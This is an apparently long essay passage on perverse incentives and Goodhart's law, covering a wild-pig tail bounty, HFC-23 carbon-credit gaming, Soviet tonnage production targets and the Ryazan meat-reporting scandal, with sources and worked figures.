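Even when a bounty passes the break-even point, not everyone will cheat. In 2007 the US Army post at Fort Benning, Georgia, began paying hunters $40 for the tail of each wild pig, and Freakonomics sent a producer, Katherine Wells, to investigate. A taxidermist told her that a domestic piglet cost $5 or $10, which left a profit of at least $30 a tail, not counting the trouble or risk. A meat processor said that people had called asking for tails, and that some cut them from the unborn young of pregnant sows. But he said there were not many such people. Almost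 nobody Wells interviewed thought cheating was widespread, and the post's biologist had no record of any.

The hunters' paperwork did look odd. They submitted each tail with a sheet recording where the pig had died, and Rob Holtfreter, an Auburn University researcher who was tracking the pigs, found claims of 30 kills in places where he thought that was impossible, including a sandy hill used by tanks. If the pigs had come from somewhere else, this was false reporting, but the hunters may also have filled in the forms carelessly or wanted to protect a favourite spot.

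Holtfreter had estimated that about 1,000 pigs lived on the post when the bounty began. A year and a half later, hunters had reported killing more than that, yet the population was growing. Imported tails could explain why the reported kills had so little effect, but not why there were more pigs. Wells found two more likely causes of the growth. A drought was ending, so the woods held more food, and the post was giving hunters free bait. Hunters filled 40-gallon buckets with leftover steaks, butter and dinner rolls from the cafeterias and emptied them in long lines. A hunter might shoot three or four pigs from a group of twenty, while the rest ate well, learned to recognise the sound of tyres on gravel, and bred. The scheme ended after three years, having cost about $125,000, enough to pay for some 3,100 tails. The bounty may therefore have helped to increase the number of pigs at Fort Benning,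 mainly through the bait, and fraud was at most a minor cause.

### Carbon credits for a by-product

The largest known scheme in which producers could pass the break-even point involved factories, auditors and the United Nations. It dealt with HFC-23, a waste gas that forms when a chemical plant makes HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for non-stick plastics. A plant typically makes between 1.5 and 4 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. Operators can lower that ratio by running the reactor carefully, but they cannot easily reach zero. For a long time, most plants in developing countries released the gas into the air.

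HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas. Under the accounting rules of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, one tonne of it counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The treaty's Clean Development Mechanism gave projects in developing countries one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent, that they kept out of the air. Companies and governments in richer countries bought the credits and counted them towards their own emissions limits. A plant that installed an incinerator could therefore claim about 11,700 credits for each tonne of HFC-23 it burned. Nineteen plants joined the scheme, eleven of them in China.

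In *Is the global carbon market working?*, Michael Wara (2007) estimated that these credits would be worth about €4.7 billion, while capturing and destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. He also estimated that a plant could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant.

To see how that is possible, suppose a plant can make 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year and sell it at €1,500 a tonne. A credit sells for €10, and destroying enough gas to earn one costs €0.20. The operator can keep the by-product down to 1.5% or let it rise to about 3%.

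| | By-product at 1.5% | By-product at about 3% |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 made and burned | 150 tonnes | 300 tonnes |
| Credits earned | 1.76 million | 3.51 million |
| Income from credits | €17.6 million | €35.1 million |
| Income from refrigerant | €15.0 million | €14.7 million |
| Cost of burning the gas | €0.35 million | €0.70 million |

Refrigerant income falls slightly in the second column because the reactor turns some of its raw material into waste. The extra 150 tonnes of HFC-23 cost the plant a little over €0.6 million in lost sales and incineration, and bring in €17.6 million from carbon credits. China took 65% of the revenue from such credits as a levy. After the levy, the plant would still keep about €6 million, roughly ten times its extra costs.

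Hanoi's farmers could profit from a one-cent reward only because rats were cheap to raise. At the refrigerant plants, producing more waste gas cost little, and the reward was far larger than the cost. That reward, which nobody had set with refrigerant plants in mind, was the market price for carbon dioxide multiplied by 11,700. The price reflected what buyers would otherwise have had to spend on cutting emissions in Europe or Japan.

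### Limits on the credits, and what plants did about them

The crediting rules included limits meant to prevent some of this. Only plants with an operating history from the early 2000s were eligible, so that nobody could build a factory just to earn credits from its waste gas. A plant could claim credits only on refrigerant output up to its highest annual level in 2000–2004. The ratio of by-product to refrigerant used to calculate credits could not exceed the plant's own past ratio or 3%, whichever was lower.

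These limits removed the reward for exceeding them, but plants still had a strong reason to produce right up to them. The limits also let Lambert Schneider, a carbon-market researcher, test whether the credits affected how plants ran. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011), he used monitoring data from registered projects to compare periods when a plant could earn credits for burning HFC-23 with periods when it could not. The plants made significantly less HFC-23 when no credits were available. Their total refrigerant output also seemed to depend mainly on how much the rules made eligible for credits.

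This evidence is stronger than the evidence from Hanoi because it comes close to showing what would have happened without the reward. The same plants, with much the same equipment, had a lower rate of waste when waste earned nothing, so the higher rate was technically avoidable. The comparison is still not an experiment, because operators knew when their eligibility would run out, and a plant may differ between two periods in other ways, such as how hard it is running. Schneider cautiously concluded that part of the claimed reductions may not have been real.

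This gaming involved no false reporting. Every extra tonne of HFC-23 existed and the incinerator destroyed it, so the meters and the auditors could all have been accurate, and a better audit of the gas would have made no difference.

Making extra gas and then burning it was harmful as well as wasteful because the burning earned credits. Suppose the invented plant would have vented 150 tonnes of HFC-23 without the scheme. With the scheme it makes 300 tonnes and burns them all, cutting its emissions by 150. But it sells credits for 300, and if the buyers use them all to justify extra emissions, total emissions rise by the equivalent of 150 tonnes of HFC-23, or about 1.76 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the plant had kept to 150 tonnes, the reduction at the plant and the extra emissions elsewhere would have cancelled out. Any HCFC-22 refrigerant made only to earn credits added to the damage,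 because it depletes the ozone layer and is itself a greenhouse gas.

### The Russian plants

Russia took part in a sister scheme called Joint Implementation, for countries with their own emission limits. Host countries could issue many of these credits with little international oversight. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia*, examined all the Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an even more powerful greenhouse gas used in electrical equipment. They tracked each project's waste gas over time to see what happened when the rules let the project earn credits by producing more of it.

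In every case, waste gas rose to levels that the plant had never reached before. A technical fault or a surge in orders might explain the rise at one plant, but it would be a strange coincidence for all of them to break their own records just when extra waste began to earn money. The study is very persuasive evidence about these factories, but it covered too few projects to be a good basis for predicting how a typical factory would respond.

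Russia's national emissions limit did little to contain the damage. A country that issued a Joint Implementation credit had to give up one unit of its national allowance, so a country that issued credits for imaginary reductions would normally have had to cut more emissions at home. But Russia's allowance was far larger than its emissions, because its industry had collapsed after 1990, so it could give up units it would never have needed.

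### Paying less for waste, then requiring its destruction

In 2010 the campaign group CDM Watch asked the board of the Clean Development Mechanism to revise its rules for HFC-23, drawing on the kind of plant data that Schneider analysed. The board delayed new credits while it investigated, and in 2011 it cut the creditable ratio to 1% for plants renewing their participation. Lowering the ratio is a better remedy than paying less for each tonne. A plant that already makes more waste than the benchmark earns nothing by making another tonne of it, but still has an incentive to burn its waste up to the credited amount. The plant could also earn more credits by making more refrigerant, until it reached its output limit.

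The European Union, the main buyer, went further and barred HFC-23 credits from its carbon market starting in May 2013. By then the price of credits under the mechanism had fallen below €1 because supply exceeded demand. A plant that could not sell its credits could save money by switching off its incinerator and venting the gas, much as the cobra breeders in the legend released their snakes once they became worthless.

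China began subsidising the destruction of HFC-23, and in 2016 India ordered its producers to burn the gas at their own expense. The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, was agreed the same year. It requires countries that join to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable from 2020, and China and India both joined in 2021. A plant that must pay to burn its waste gas gains nothing by making more of it. It can still save money by not burning the gas, so the rule depends on enforcement.

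Air measurements suggest that enforcement is difficult. Stanley and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, estimated world emissions from atmospheric concentrations. If the cuts reported by China and India had been real, emissions should have dropped by 87% between 2014 and 2017. Instead they reached about 15,900 tonnes in 2018, more than in any earlier year. Adam and colleagues (2024), in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, found that emissions later fell from about 17,300 tonnes in 2019 to 14,000 in 2023, still far above the level expected under full compliance. These global totals cannot identify which plants vented the gas, and some of it may come from factories that never took part in the credit scheme. But they measure the gas that reached the air, so a plant cannot improve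 them by making more HFC-23 and burning it, as it could to earn credits.

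## Soviet production plans set in tons

Soviet factory managers earned bonuses by the ton, much as the refrigerant plants earned credits, but for goods that people needed rather than for waste gas. This gave rise to the best-known joke about targets, in which a factory fulfils its plan by making one enormous nail. The evidence that this happened is poor, but there is much better evidence for less dramatic cases of the same behaviour in steel, window glass and furniture.

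### From Moscow to the factory

Soviet political leaders decided what the country should have more of. Gosplan, the state planning committee, turned these priorities into output figures, using production returns from earlier years and requests for materials from below. For important goods it drew up a *material balance*, which compared the expected supply of a good with its expected use. The ministry in charge of each industry then divided the total among its factories. Each manager received an output target, a separate plan for supplies, and limits on wages and costs. These often contradicted one another, according to Alec Nove's *An Economic History of the USSR* (1992). Many of the cases that people still quote come from Nove's books.

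Soviet planners had too much to keep track of. When Nikita Khrushchev reorganised industry in the late 1950s, Time put the number of state enterprises at more than 200,000. Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017) counts 12 million identifiable goods but fewer than 30,000 material balances, or about one for every 400 goods. The plans left out millions of goods and included millions more only as part of a total. If the total was for men's footwear, factories could meet it by making casual shoes while work boots ran short.

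Soviet planners needed a common unit to add up goods of different sizes, such as sheets of steel. They often used tons for basic materials, and could use square metres for glass or cloth. But Harrison (2002) explains in *Economic Growth and Slowdown* that Moscow could control only a handful of key products this way. Most targets were for the gross value of output in roubles, at officially fixed prices. Weight quotas were therefore less common than jokes about them suggest, although they covered some of the most important goods in the economy.

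Planners were supposed to set the total tonnage by adding up what all the users wanted. Nove writes that they never had the time or the information to do this, so they started from past performance. It would then have taken a "miraculous coincidence" for the mix of goods that suited a mill's customers to add up to exactly its target.

Plan fulfilment was the only important source of managers' bonuses. Western economists called the figure the authorities used to judge fulfilment a *success indicator*, as in Nove's 1958 article *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry*. Lecture slides by Grigoriadis show that the basic bonus began at 100% of the plan. Bain, Miller and colleagues, in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, describe a fixed sum for reaching the target and a further reward for exceeding it.

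Because the bonus for meeting the target was a fixed sum, the last few tons needed to reach it were very valuable to the manager. Suppose a manager gets 600 roubles for producing 1,000 tons in a month and nothing for 990. The final ten tons are then worth 60 roubles each to the manager, regardless of their value to anyone else. Filling a small, awkward order in the last week would put the bonus at risk. Managers had little reason to exceed the target by much, however, because a good year tended to bring a higher target the next year.

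### The giant nail

The story of the giant nail comes from a cartoon in *Krokodil*, a Soviet satirical magazine. A worker asks who needs a nail like that, and the factory boss answers that the main thing is that they have fulfilled the nail plan in one go. One account dates the cartoon to the fifth issue of 1954, and another to about 1960. Retellings have added details, such as the two giant cranes and the manager receiving the Order of Lenin in the American economist Paul Craig Roberts's version.

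Jokes of this kind were respectable, and after Stalin's death in 1953 the state itself sponsored satire against bureaucrats, including the posters described in Harvard Magazine's *The Fighting Pencil*. A cartoon about a foolish boss also suited the authorities because it blamed the boss rather than the people who had set the plan. The cartoon shows that the editors expected readers to recognise this type of boss, but it is not evidence that a nail factory ever did this.

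In 1957 the American magazine Newsweek reported as fact that a nail factory at Kuibyshev, on the Volga, had a quota for the number of nails, and that the manager met it by making only small ones. According to the story, when builders complained that they could not get large nails, officials based the quota on weight instead, and the manager switched to making only large nails. He never made medium ones, because neither quota gave him a reason to.

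Newsweek's report names a city and describes a plausible sequence of events, but it gives no manager's name, date or document. If the cartoon appeared in 1954, the magazine may have repeated an embellished version of a joke. If the cartoon appeared around 1960, the report came first. Nobody has shown whether either was based on a real factory.

### Thick steel and heavy chandeliers

Nove gave the example of steel mills that rolled their sheet too thick because the plan was in tons, and an order for thin sheet put the plan at risk. He also cited Khrushchev's complaints, published in the Communist Party newspaper *Pravda* on 2 July 1959, about heavy chandeliers, which factories made for the same reason, and oversized sofas, which were the easiest way for furniture makers to fulfil a plan in roubles. In his 1977 book *The Soviet Economic System*, Nove added that paper was too thick as well.

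Nove fairly calls such examples "semi-anecdotal", since he does not say how many mills behaved this way or how much steel they wasted. But a head of government had no obvious reason to invent defects in his own country's furniture, and the steel case follows directly from the arithmetic of a plan set in tons.

A cubic metre of steel weighs about 7.85 tons. A thousand tons therefore makes about 63,700 square metres of sheet 2 mm thick, but only about 42,500 square metres at 3 mm. Thinner sheet also takes more rolling. Suppose that in ten days a mill can produce any one of the following:

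| Thickness | Weight rolled in ten days | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mm | 1,000 tons | 42,500 square metres |
| 2 mm | 800 tons | 51,000 square metres |
| 1 mm | 450 tons | 57,300 square metres |

A customer that makes refrigerator doors wants 2 mm steel sheet, but a mill with a target of 1,000 tons will roll 3 mm sheet. If it rolled 2 mm sheet, it would cover 20% more area with 20% less steel, but it would report meeting only 80% of its target and lose its bonus. If the planners notice and set a target of 55,000 square metres instead, the mill will switch to 1 mm sheet, which may be too flimsy for a door.

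The 2 mm sheet doesn't score highest on either measure, and neither do the medium nails in Newsweek's story. A measure that always rises or always falls with thickness is highest at one end of the range. Changing the unit moves production from one extreme to the other, skipping the sizes in between, which are often the ones people want.

A plan in roubles had a similar effect on sofas. Soviet officials usually set a product's price by adding a mark-up to the cost of production, so a sofa that used more wood and cloth had a higher price and counted for more. In a hypothetical factory that can spend 20,000 roubles a month on wages, a small sofa takes 60 roubles of materials and 40 of wages, and a large one takes 110 and 50. Leaving out the mark-up, the factory can make 500 small sofas worth 50,000 roubles or 400 large ones worth 64,000. Making the large ones raises its recorded output by 28%,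 but uses nearly 50% more material and produces 100 fewer sofas.

Road haulage had a target in ton-kilometres, the weight of a load multiplied by the distance it travels. Nove reports that lorries made useless journeys to fulfil it. Driving five tons of sand 100 kilometres and back would add 1,000 ton-kilometres to the record without delivering any sand. Because the lorries made the trips, this was gaming, not false reporting.

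Targets set by weight could also discourage factories from making better products. Michael Ellman's *Planning Problems in the USSR* describes a chemical equipment factory in Tambov that avoided switching to superior models because they were lighter and its output was measured by weight. If an old machine weighs ten tons and the new one eight, a factory that builds 100 machines would report 800 tons instead of 1,000 after switching. Nove found managers wary of new designs in general, since any changeover temporarily interrupts production and puts the target at risk.

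### A shortfall hidden in a surplus

In 1954 the Soviet ministry responsible for steel exceeded its plan for rolled metal by 173,000 tons, but it fell short by 155,000 tons on special steel sections, which were already scarce, by 85,000 tons on rolled wire and by 25,000 tons on wheels. These figures come from a July 1955 speech by the premier, Nikolai Bulganin, which *The Product Mix* (Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman, 1962) quotes at length. The three shortfalls total 265,000 tons, so the ministry must have exceeded its plan for all other rolled metal by about 438,000 tons.

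Bulganin found the same pattern in other ministries. The electrical equipment ministry beat its overall plan but missed its targets for large motors, transformers and turbine generators.

These figures are better evidence than the chandeliers because they show the total and its parts moving in opposite directions across a whole industry. They don't show why this happened. Managers may have favoured whatever added tons most easily, or the mills may have lacked the equipment to roll more wire. The quantities were modest for an industry that was to produce nearly 55 million tons of steel in 1958, but a surplus of girders can't make up for a shortage of railway wheels.

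Newspaper complaints need more caution. Nove warned in 1956, in a passage that Nutter and colleagues reprint, that they could easily be assembled into a picture "comforting for the complacent but fundamentally inaccurate". The authorities chose what to publicise, and a burst of criticism might reflect a new campaign or an attempt to discredit a minister. Western firms could keep their blunders private. Nove added that an industry staffed by "half-trained ex-peasants" would spoil much of its work under any system. Nutter and his colleagues accepted most of this but thought the warning too strong, because complaints across many products tended to cluster when industry was struggling to meet its quantity targets. One would expect this pattern if managers were sacrificing quality to reach the total.

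### What happened when planners changed the measure

Window glass is the only case in which records show when the unit of measurement changed, why, and with what results. In the early 1930s planners measured glass in tons. This made sense for planning because sand and alkali, which go into glass, were also measured by weight, so it was easy to calculate how much of each a factory needed. Factories responded by making the thickest and heaviest glass they could, which used up scarce alkali and worsened a severe glass shortage. Gregory Grossman, the economist whose history of the episode Nutter and his colleagues quote, mentions as a second cause that factories were still learning a new continuous process and had trouble making thin sheets with it.

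On 2 April 1934 the government ordered factories to count window glass in square metres and glassware by the piece. Window glass then became thinner, averaging about 2 mm by the mid-1950s. At that time, 30 to 35% of the sheet glass sent to building sites seems to have arrived broken, because it was thin and people handled it carelessly.

The second unit also distorted production, though perhaps less than the first. A ton of glass covers 50% more area at 2 mm than at 3 mm, so even if a third of the thin glass breaks, the rest covers as many windows as a ton of 3 mm glass that arrives intact. Compared with the very thick panes of the early 1930s, the thin glass probably glazed more windows for each ton of alkali. But it wasted transport and labour, and the surviving panes were weaker. Nutter and his colleagues considered both extremes wasteful, given the best process available.

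Measuring output in roubles avoided the choice between tons and square metres, but it rewarded expensive materials, as with the sofas. It also gave factories a reason to introduce products that were hardly new, because they could bargain for a higher official price on anything that had no price yet. Planners tried to remove the reward for costly materials with an indicator called the *normed value of processing*, which credited a factory with a standard amount for the work it did on a product. Under this indicator, a simpler design that saves labour is unattractive because it earns the factory less credit.

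Planners also added requirements for the bonus. As well as reaching the output total, a manager might have to deliver the planned assortment of goods, reduce costs and stay within the wages plan. This ruled out the crudest tricks. But pressure to cut costs often hindered improvements in quality, and adding targets made it more likely that meeting one would mean missing another. Harrison notes that planners also had to set each extra control consistently, monitor it and enforce it.

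Long lists of targets overwhelmed the planners who had to write them, but planners could not simply drop most of the targets. Nove writes that if frying pans or electric irons were not in the plan, factories tended not to make them and used the capacity for something the planners had asked for.

The state had already tried to enforce quality with threats. A decree of 10 July 1940 made it a crime to produce defective or incomplete goods, punishable by five to eight years in prison. Fifteen years later Bulganin was still demanding severe punishment for managers who neglected quality. Harrison argues that the threats failed because the authorities could not credibly threaten harsh punishment for minor violations, and there were so many controls that every manager was violating some of them.

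In 1957 Khrushchev abolished most industrial ministries and put factories under 105 regional councils. The councils kept scarce materials for their own regions because they could judge only local needs. An official in Omsk could not tell whether a request from Kharkov was urgent. Moscow had to take back control of one product after another.

Khrushchev's successors brought back the ministries and made further, sensible changes to the indicators to curb known abuses. The reform that the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, announced in September 1965 replaced gross output with the value of sales, so that a factory would gain nothing by making goods nobody would buy. Value added was to count too, so that using more materials would not improve a factory's results. Bonuses were to come from funds that depended on profit.

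*Problems of Raising Efficiency*, a Soviet assessment of the reform, reported that profits at enterprises on the new system were almost 25% higher in 1966 than in 1965. It acknowledged that comparing these enterprises with the rest of their industry was misleading, because the state had so far moved only the most efficient ones to the new system. It also rejected overfulfilment of the plan as a test of success, because a good factory with a demanding plan might narrowly miss its target.

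The trouble came from wholesale prices, which officials reformed in 1966–67 for the first time since 1949 but still set using production costs and a formula. A useful product with a low official price brought in little profit, so factories that were free to choose made less of it. Planners intervened again to order the missing goods, which overrode contracts between firms and made profit a poor guide to a manager's performance. The reform faded in the early 1970s. Another decree to improve planning followed in 1979, and the American economist Gertrude Schroeder called the whole sequence a treadmill.

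### Would prices and customers have solved it?

This history suggests another diagnosis, that the fault lay in the lack of meaningful prices and of customers who could go elsewhere, and that no choice of indicator could have made up for it. In a market, a mill that insists on rolling thick sheet loses its customers to one that will roll thin, so nobody in the capital has to specify the thickness. A Soviet factory took its steel from the supplier the plan assigned, and because steel was always short, it was usually glad to get any. Nove stresses that Soviet prices were not meant, even in theory, to signal what people wanted, so managers had only the plan to go by in deciding what to make.

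This explains why successive replacement measures failed. Tons, square metres and roubles were all substitutes for the usefulness of the goods, and the people who could judge usefulness had no influence on the bonus. The Kosygin reform also fits this explanation, since it directed managers to pursue profit while officials still fixed the prices that determined it. Because no Soviet government of the period let prices move freely, the reform doesn't show how well Soviet factories would have behaved under free prices.

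Some evidence suggests that a customer with the power to refuse would not have been enough. Ministry of Agriculture agents inspected machinery before it went to farms, and in the first nine months of 1956 they sent back more than 15% of it. At the Stalingrad tractor plant, they rejected 28% of one model. Factories went on producing bad tractors anyway, probably because they knew the ministry had nowhere else to buy tractors.

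Production targets and the lack of market prices can't easily explain why Soviet weapons were better than Soviet consumer goods, since both were made under the same system. Nutter and his colleagues tell of a Western military attaché who admired the guns of a Soviet anti-aircraft battery during an air raid, then broke a dozen Soviet matches trying to light his pipe and wondered how the same people could have made both. The researchers attributed the difference to priority. Arms factories got the best materials and workers, and the state cared whether a gun fired. This is only an anecdote, but it agrees with their broader finding that quality rose in metallurgy, machinery and munitions while it improved slowly or declined in most consumer goods.

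The state could not give everything priority. Nove argues that Stalin's system worked to some extent because it had a few overriding aims and let the effects of planning mistakes fall on housing, farming and consumer goods. When Stalin's successors began to care about those too, planners had many more things to get right and no low-priority sector left to bear the effects of their mistakes.

The missing-prices diagnosis is compatible with Goodhart's law, because planners without useful prices had to reward some proxy, which managers then gamed. Harrison himself describes Soviet production statistics as a strong illustration of Goodhart's law. Market prices alone don't prevent gaming. The carbon market had real prices and paying customers, yet refrigerant plants still made extra waste gas for money, because buyers wanted valid credits and had little reason to care how the gas had been produced.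 Customers prevent this kind of gaming when they use the product themselves and can switch to another seller.

### The output was mostly real

The anecdotes can leave the impression that Soviet industry made little except useless objects. The record of the seven-year plan for 1959–65 contradicts that. Nove gives these official figures:

| | 1958 | Plan for 1965 | Result in 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
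| Steel (million tons) | 54.9 | 86–91 | 91.0 |
| Oil (million tons) | 113 | 230–240 | 242.9 |
| Electricity (billion kWh) | 235 | 500–520 | 507 |
| Mineral fertiliser (million tons) | 12 | 35 | 31.6 |
| Meat (million tons) | 3.37 | 6.13 | 5.25 |
| Grain (million tons) | 134.7 | 164–180 | 121.1 |

Steel output, measured in tons, rose by 66% in seven years, or about 7.5% a year. Heavier products could hardly account for the whole increase, because mills would have had to go from 2 mm sheet to 3.3 mm and make every rail, pipe and girder heavier in the same proportion. If sheet was already too thick in 1958 and stayed equally thick, the tonnage overstated the usefulness of the steel in both years but gave the right growth rate. Electricity output, which is not measured by weight, also grew, more than doubling.

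A ton of Soviet coal in 1955 gave about 10% less heat than a ton in 1928, mainly because lignite, a cheap, low-grade coal, had grown from 9% of output to 29%. Measuring the growth of Soviet energy by the weight of coal would therefore overstate it. The change doesn't prove that mine managers were gaming their targets, since lignite may have been sensible to mine, but a target in tons would have given them no reason to avoid it.

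Harrison compares the official growth rates for the whole economy with two independent estimates, one by the US Central Intelligence Agency and the other by Grigorii Khanin, a Soviet economist who distrusted the official statistics.

| Average growth per year | Official | CIA | Khanin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–65 | 6.5% | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| 1965–70 | 7.7% | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 1980–85 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 0.6% |

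On these estimates, between a quarter and a third of the growth that officials reported for 1960–65 did not happen. Gaming is only one possible reason for the gap. The official series and the CIA's also measure slightly different things, and hidden price rises would inflate a total in roubles even if every manager were honest. The CIA's critics thought its figures were still too high, because they relied on Soviet production data and counted goods regardless of how useful they were. But growth of more than 4% a year suggests that the economy as a whole was much less distorted than the story of the giant nails implies.

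It is harder to say whether the country would have done better without such targets, because there is no Soviet economy without them for comparison. By Harrison's figures, output per head rose from 20% of the American level in 1929 to 36% in 1973 and then stopped catching up. Harrison also judges that the Soviet economy began and ended at about the world average. Success indicators alone probably do not explain the slowdown, since factories also worked under them during the fast growth of the 1950s. Harrison thinks much of that growth was recovery from the war, which would have ended whatever the planners measured.

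## Ryazan's meat pledge and false reporting in the Soviet Union

Soviet mills that gamed their targets by rolling steel too thick still delivered real steel. But when a target was more than a factory or farm could produce, many managers reported goods that did not exist. Russians called these fictitious goods *pripiski*, or "add-ons". The most notorious case came from Ryazan, a farming region south-east of Moscow, whose leaders announced in December 1959 that it had tripled its meat deliveries in a year.

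### How Ryazan reached 150,000 tons

In 1957 Khrushchev promised that the Soviet Union would catch up with the United States in meat, milk and butter production per person, which meant roughly tripling meat production. Ryazan looked like a good place to start because it had reported tripling its milk yields between 1953 and 1958. But *Scandal in Riazan* (2013), Gorlizki's study based on party archives, found that officials had padded the milk figures too.

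The Ryazan region delivered 48,400 tons of meat to the state in 1958, and its plan for 1959 was 51,000. On 30 December 1958 a regional party conference pledged 75,000. Three days later an official arrived from Moscow and asked, supposedly on Khrushchev's behalf, for 150,000. Aleksei Larionov, the region's party chief, agreed, and *Pravda* printed the new pledge on 9 January. *Тульское «рязанское дело»* (Kometchikov, 2022), a study of the same campaign in neighbouring Tula, reports that Khrushchev came to Ryazan in February and pinned the Order of Lenin to the region's banner.

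By 1 October the region had reported about 77,000 tons, or about 280 tons a day. Over the next ten days it reported another 26,300 tons, a daily average more than nine times as high, and declared that it had fulfilled two annual plans. A senior statistician in Moscow grew suspicious and sent two inspectors, but he recalled them when Larionov complained.

At a Kremlin reception on 16 October, Khrushchev told Ryazan's delegates that if they found they would fall a little short of their pledge, they should say so honestly and the party would not condemn them. This account comes from *Выступление заместителя председателя Бюро ЦК КПСС по РСФСР А.Б. Аристова на пленуме* (Aristov, 1961), a speech to the Ryazan party by the deputy head of the Central Committee's bureau for Russia.

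Larionov pressed on and set up a commission whose members telephoned district officials at four or six in the morning to demand more meat. His deputy recalled warning him that the region did not have enough animals, and that handing over light and young cattle would destroy its reserves. Larionov replied that they had given their word. In mid-December the newspapers announced a total of 150,000 tons. Larionov became a Hero of Socialist Labour and pledged 200,000 tons for 1960.

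A party commission later worked out where the 150,000 tons had come from. Gorlizki gives its estimates:

| Source of the reported meat | Tons |
|---|---|
| Ryazan's own production | about 60,000 |
| Purchases, often from outside the region | 39,500 |
| Cattle counted as delivered but left on farms to fatten | 31,200 |
| Receipts for meat that nobody delivered | 16,800 |

The purchases were legal. Buyers went to neighbouring regions and even to shops in Moscow, spending 237 million roubles, or about 6,000 roubles a ton. This was gaming because the meat was real but did not add to the country's supply.

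Most of the rest was false reporting. A decree of August 1959 let farms weigh thin cattle, count them towards the plan and keep them for fattening. Ryazan had permission to do this with 10,000 tons and claimed more than three times as much. One of Larionov's aides said Khrushchev had approved the higher figure. Officials counted some animals twice and invented others. The fake receipts relied on a rule that let a region sell half of its above-plan meat locally. On paper, shops sold the meat back to the farms, which delivered it to the state again as new. Gorlizki thinks the commission underestimated this part.

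An auditor could have caught the false receipts, and several people did notice them. In April 1960 Aleksei Evtiukhin, who worked for a district procurement office, wrote to Khrushchev that within a few days the farms had fulfilled their plan and the village shops had made a profit, and asked where the meat was. The district's party secretary called a meeting at which one speaker after another denounced Evtiukhin as a drunkard. More than 60 local dignitaries signed a denial, and he backed down. The people who could have confirmed the figures had helped to produce them or depended on someone who had.

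### The collapse

Larionov killed himself on 22 September 1960, as Moscow prepared to dismiss him. Aristov reported the following January that Ryazan had delivered a total of 168,000 tons in 1959 and the first eleven months of 1960, against pledges of 350,000. He said 102,000 tons of this came from 1959, which leaves about 66,000 for 1960, though he rounded this to 60,000.

Popular accounts say that deliveries fell to 30,000 tons in 1960. That figure may be the year's total minus the 31,200 tons of cattle still owed from the year before, because Aristov said that some of the 1960 meat had gone to cover that shortfall.

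Even his figures were partly false. He praised Ryazan for genuinely fulfilling two plans in 1959, although a month earlier he had attended a closed meeting at which Dmitrii Polianskii, a member of the party's top leadership, said that the region had produced only 60,000 tons and that there had been no second plan, let alone a third.

The campaign was meant to provide more meat for Soviet consumers, and it may have raised real deliveries for a year. Ryazan's own farms delivered about 24% more in 1959 than the region had reported for 1958. But some of that increase came from animals that the farms needed later. Gorlizki writes that hundreds of thousands of cattle were slaughtered. In a speech quoted in the CIA's *Current Problems of Soviet Agriculture* (1961), Khrushchev admitted that some Ryazan farms had cut their herds and so damaged their prospects for the next year. The region's collective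 farms ended up almost 350 million roubles in debt. A drought in the first half of 1960 also hurt them, so the campaign does not explain all of that year's trouble.

The damage spread beyond Ryazan because officials elsewhere used similar methods. Zelenin (2012), in *N.S. Khrushchev's Agrarian Policy and Agriculture in the USSR*, reports that they took collective farmers' own animals for little or nothing and counted them as deliveries. But livestock numbers did not collapse nationwide. *Поголовье скота*, an official table of livestock numbers, lists 70.8 million cattle at the start of 1959 and 75.8 million two years later. Farms may have padded those figures as well, though probably not by enough to hide a collapse.

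### Unfinished flats and imaginary potatoes

False reporting of the kind seen in Ryazan was not unusual in the Soviet Union, though its scale there was. Harrison's *Forging Success* (2009) used long-secret Soviet records to study false accounting between 1943 and 1962. The first of its two sets of cases came from a crackdown that began with a secret decree in July 1946. Over four months the courts heard 129 cases, convicted 242 of the 249 defendants and sentenced four to death. Summaries of 59 cases survive in the ministry reports Harrison used. The second set came from the party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by members. It reported on 101 cases and found 88 proven.

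The commission's files include a housing scandal in Chelyabinsk, an industrial city in the Urals. In the last days of December 1960, city leaders accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished. The blocks lacked floors, plaster, water, drainage and heating, and some had no roofs. The city reported more than half of the year's housing as completed that month, as it had in previous Decembers. Repairs had already cost 16 million roubles for the new housing of 1958 and 11 million for that of 1959. The false reports brought the city administration large bonuses, including a million roubles in 1959 for fulfilling a plan that it had illegally reduced.

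Officials in the Ovruch district of Ukraine gave farms credit for potatoes that were never delivered. The western part of the republic was 147,000 tons short of its potato plan in November 1960, so the government let farms meet the plan with certificates for potatoes that they would send in the spring. Ovruch's leaders gave local farms receipts for 2,000 tons, and the procurement office paid the farms 340 roubles a ton. By spring the farms had used up the potatoes. Under the agreement they had to pay the office the retail price of 700 roubles a ton, so they lost 720,000 roubles overall. On paper the farms had met their plan and the office had bought and sold 2,000 tons at the usual margin, but the industrial towns of eastern Ukraine never got the potatoes.

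The median false claim was 22% of the plan in the court cases and 16% in the party cases, but only ten court files and 29 party files recorded the amount. These figures also overstate the size of an ordinary false claim. The control commission mostly took up complaints that local committees had failed to settle, and half of its cases came from the fifth of the population living closest to Moscow. The court summaries came only from republics that chose to report.

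Only five of the 39 measured cases involved falsifications of less than 4% of the plan. Yet former Soviet managers and officials told Western researchers that small falsifications were common and large ones were dangerous. Harrison concludes that most false reporting was minor and went undetected. He supports this with surveys of scientists, in which about 2% admitted to fabricating or falsifying data and up to a third admitted to lesser misconduct. Scientists are a poor stand-in for Soviet managers, but the interviews also support his conclusion.

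### Did harder plans produce more lies?

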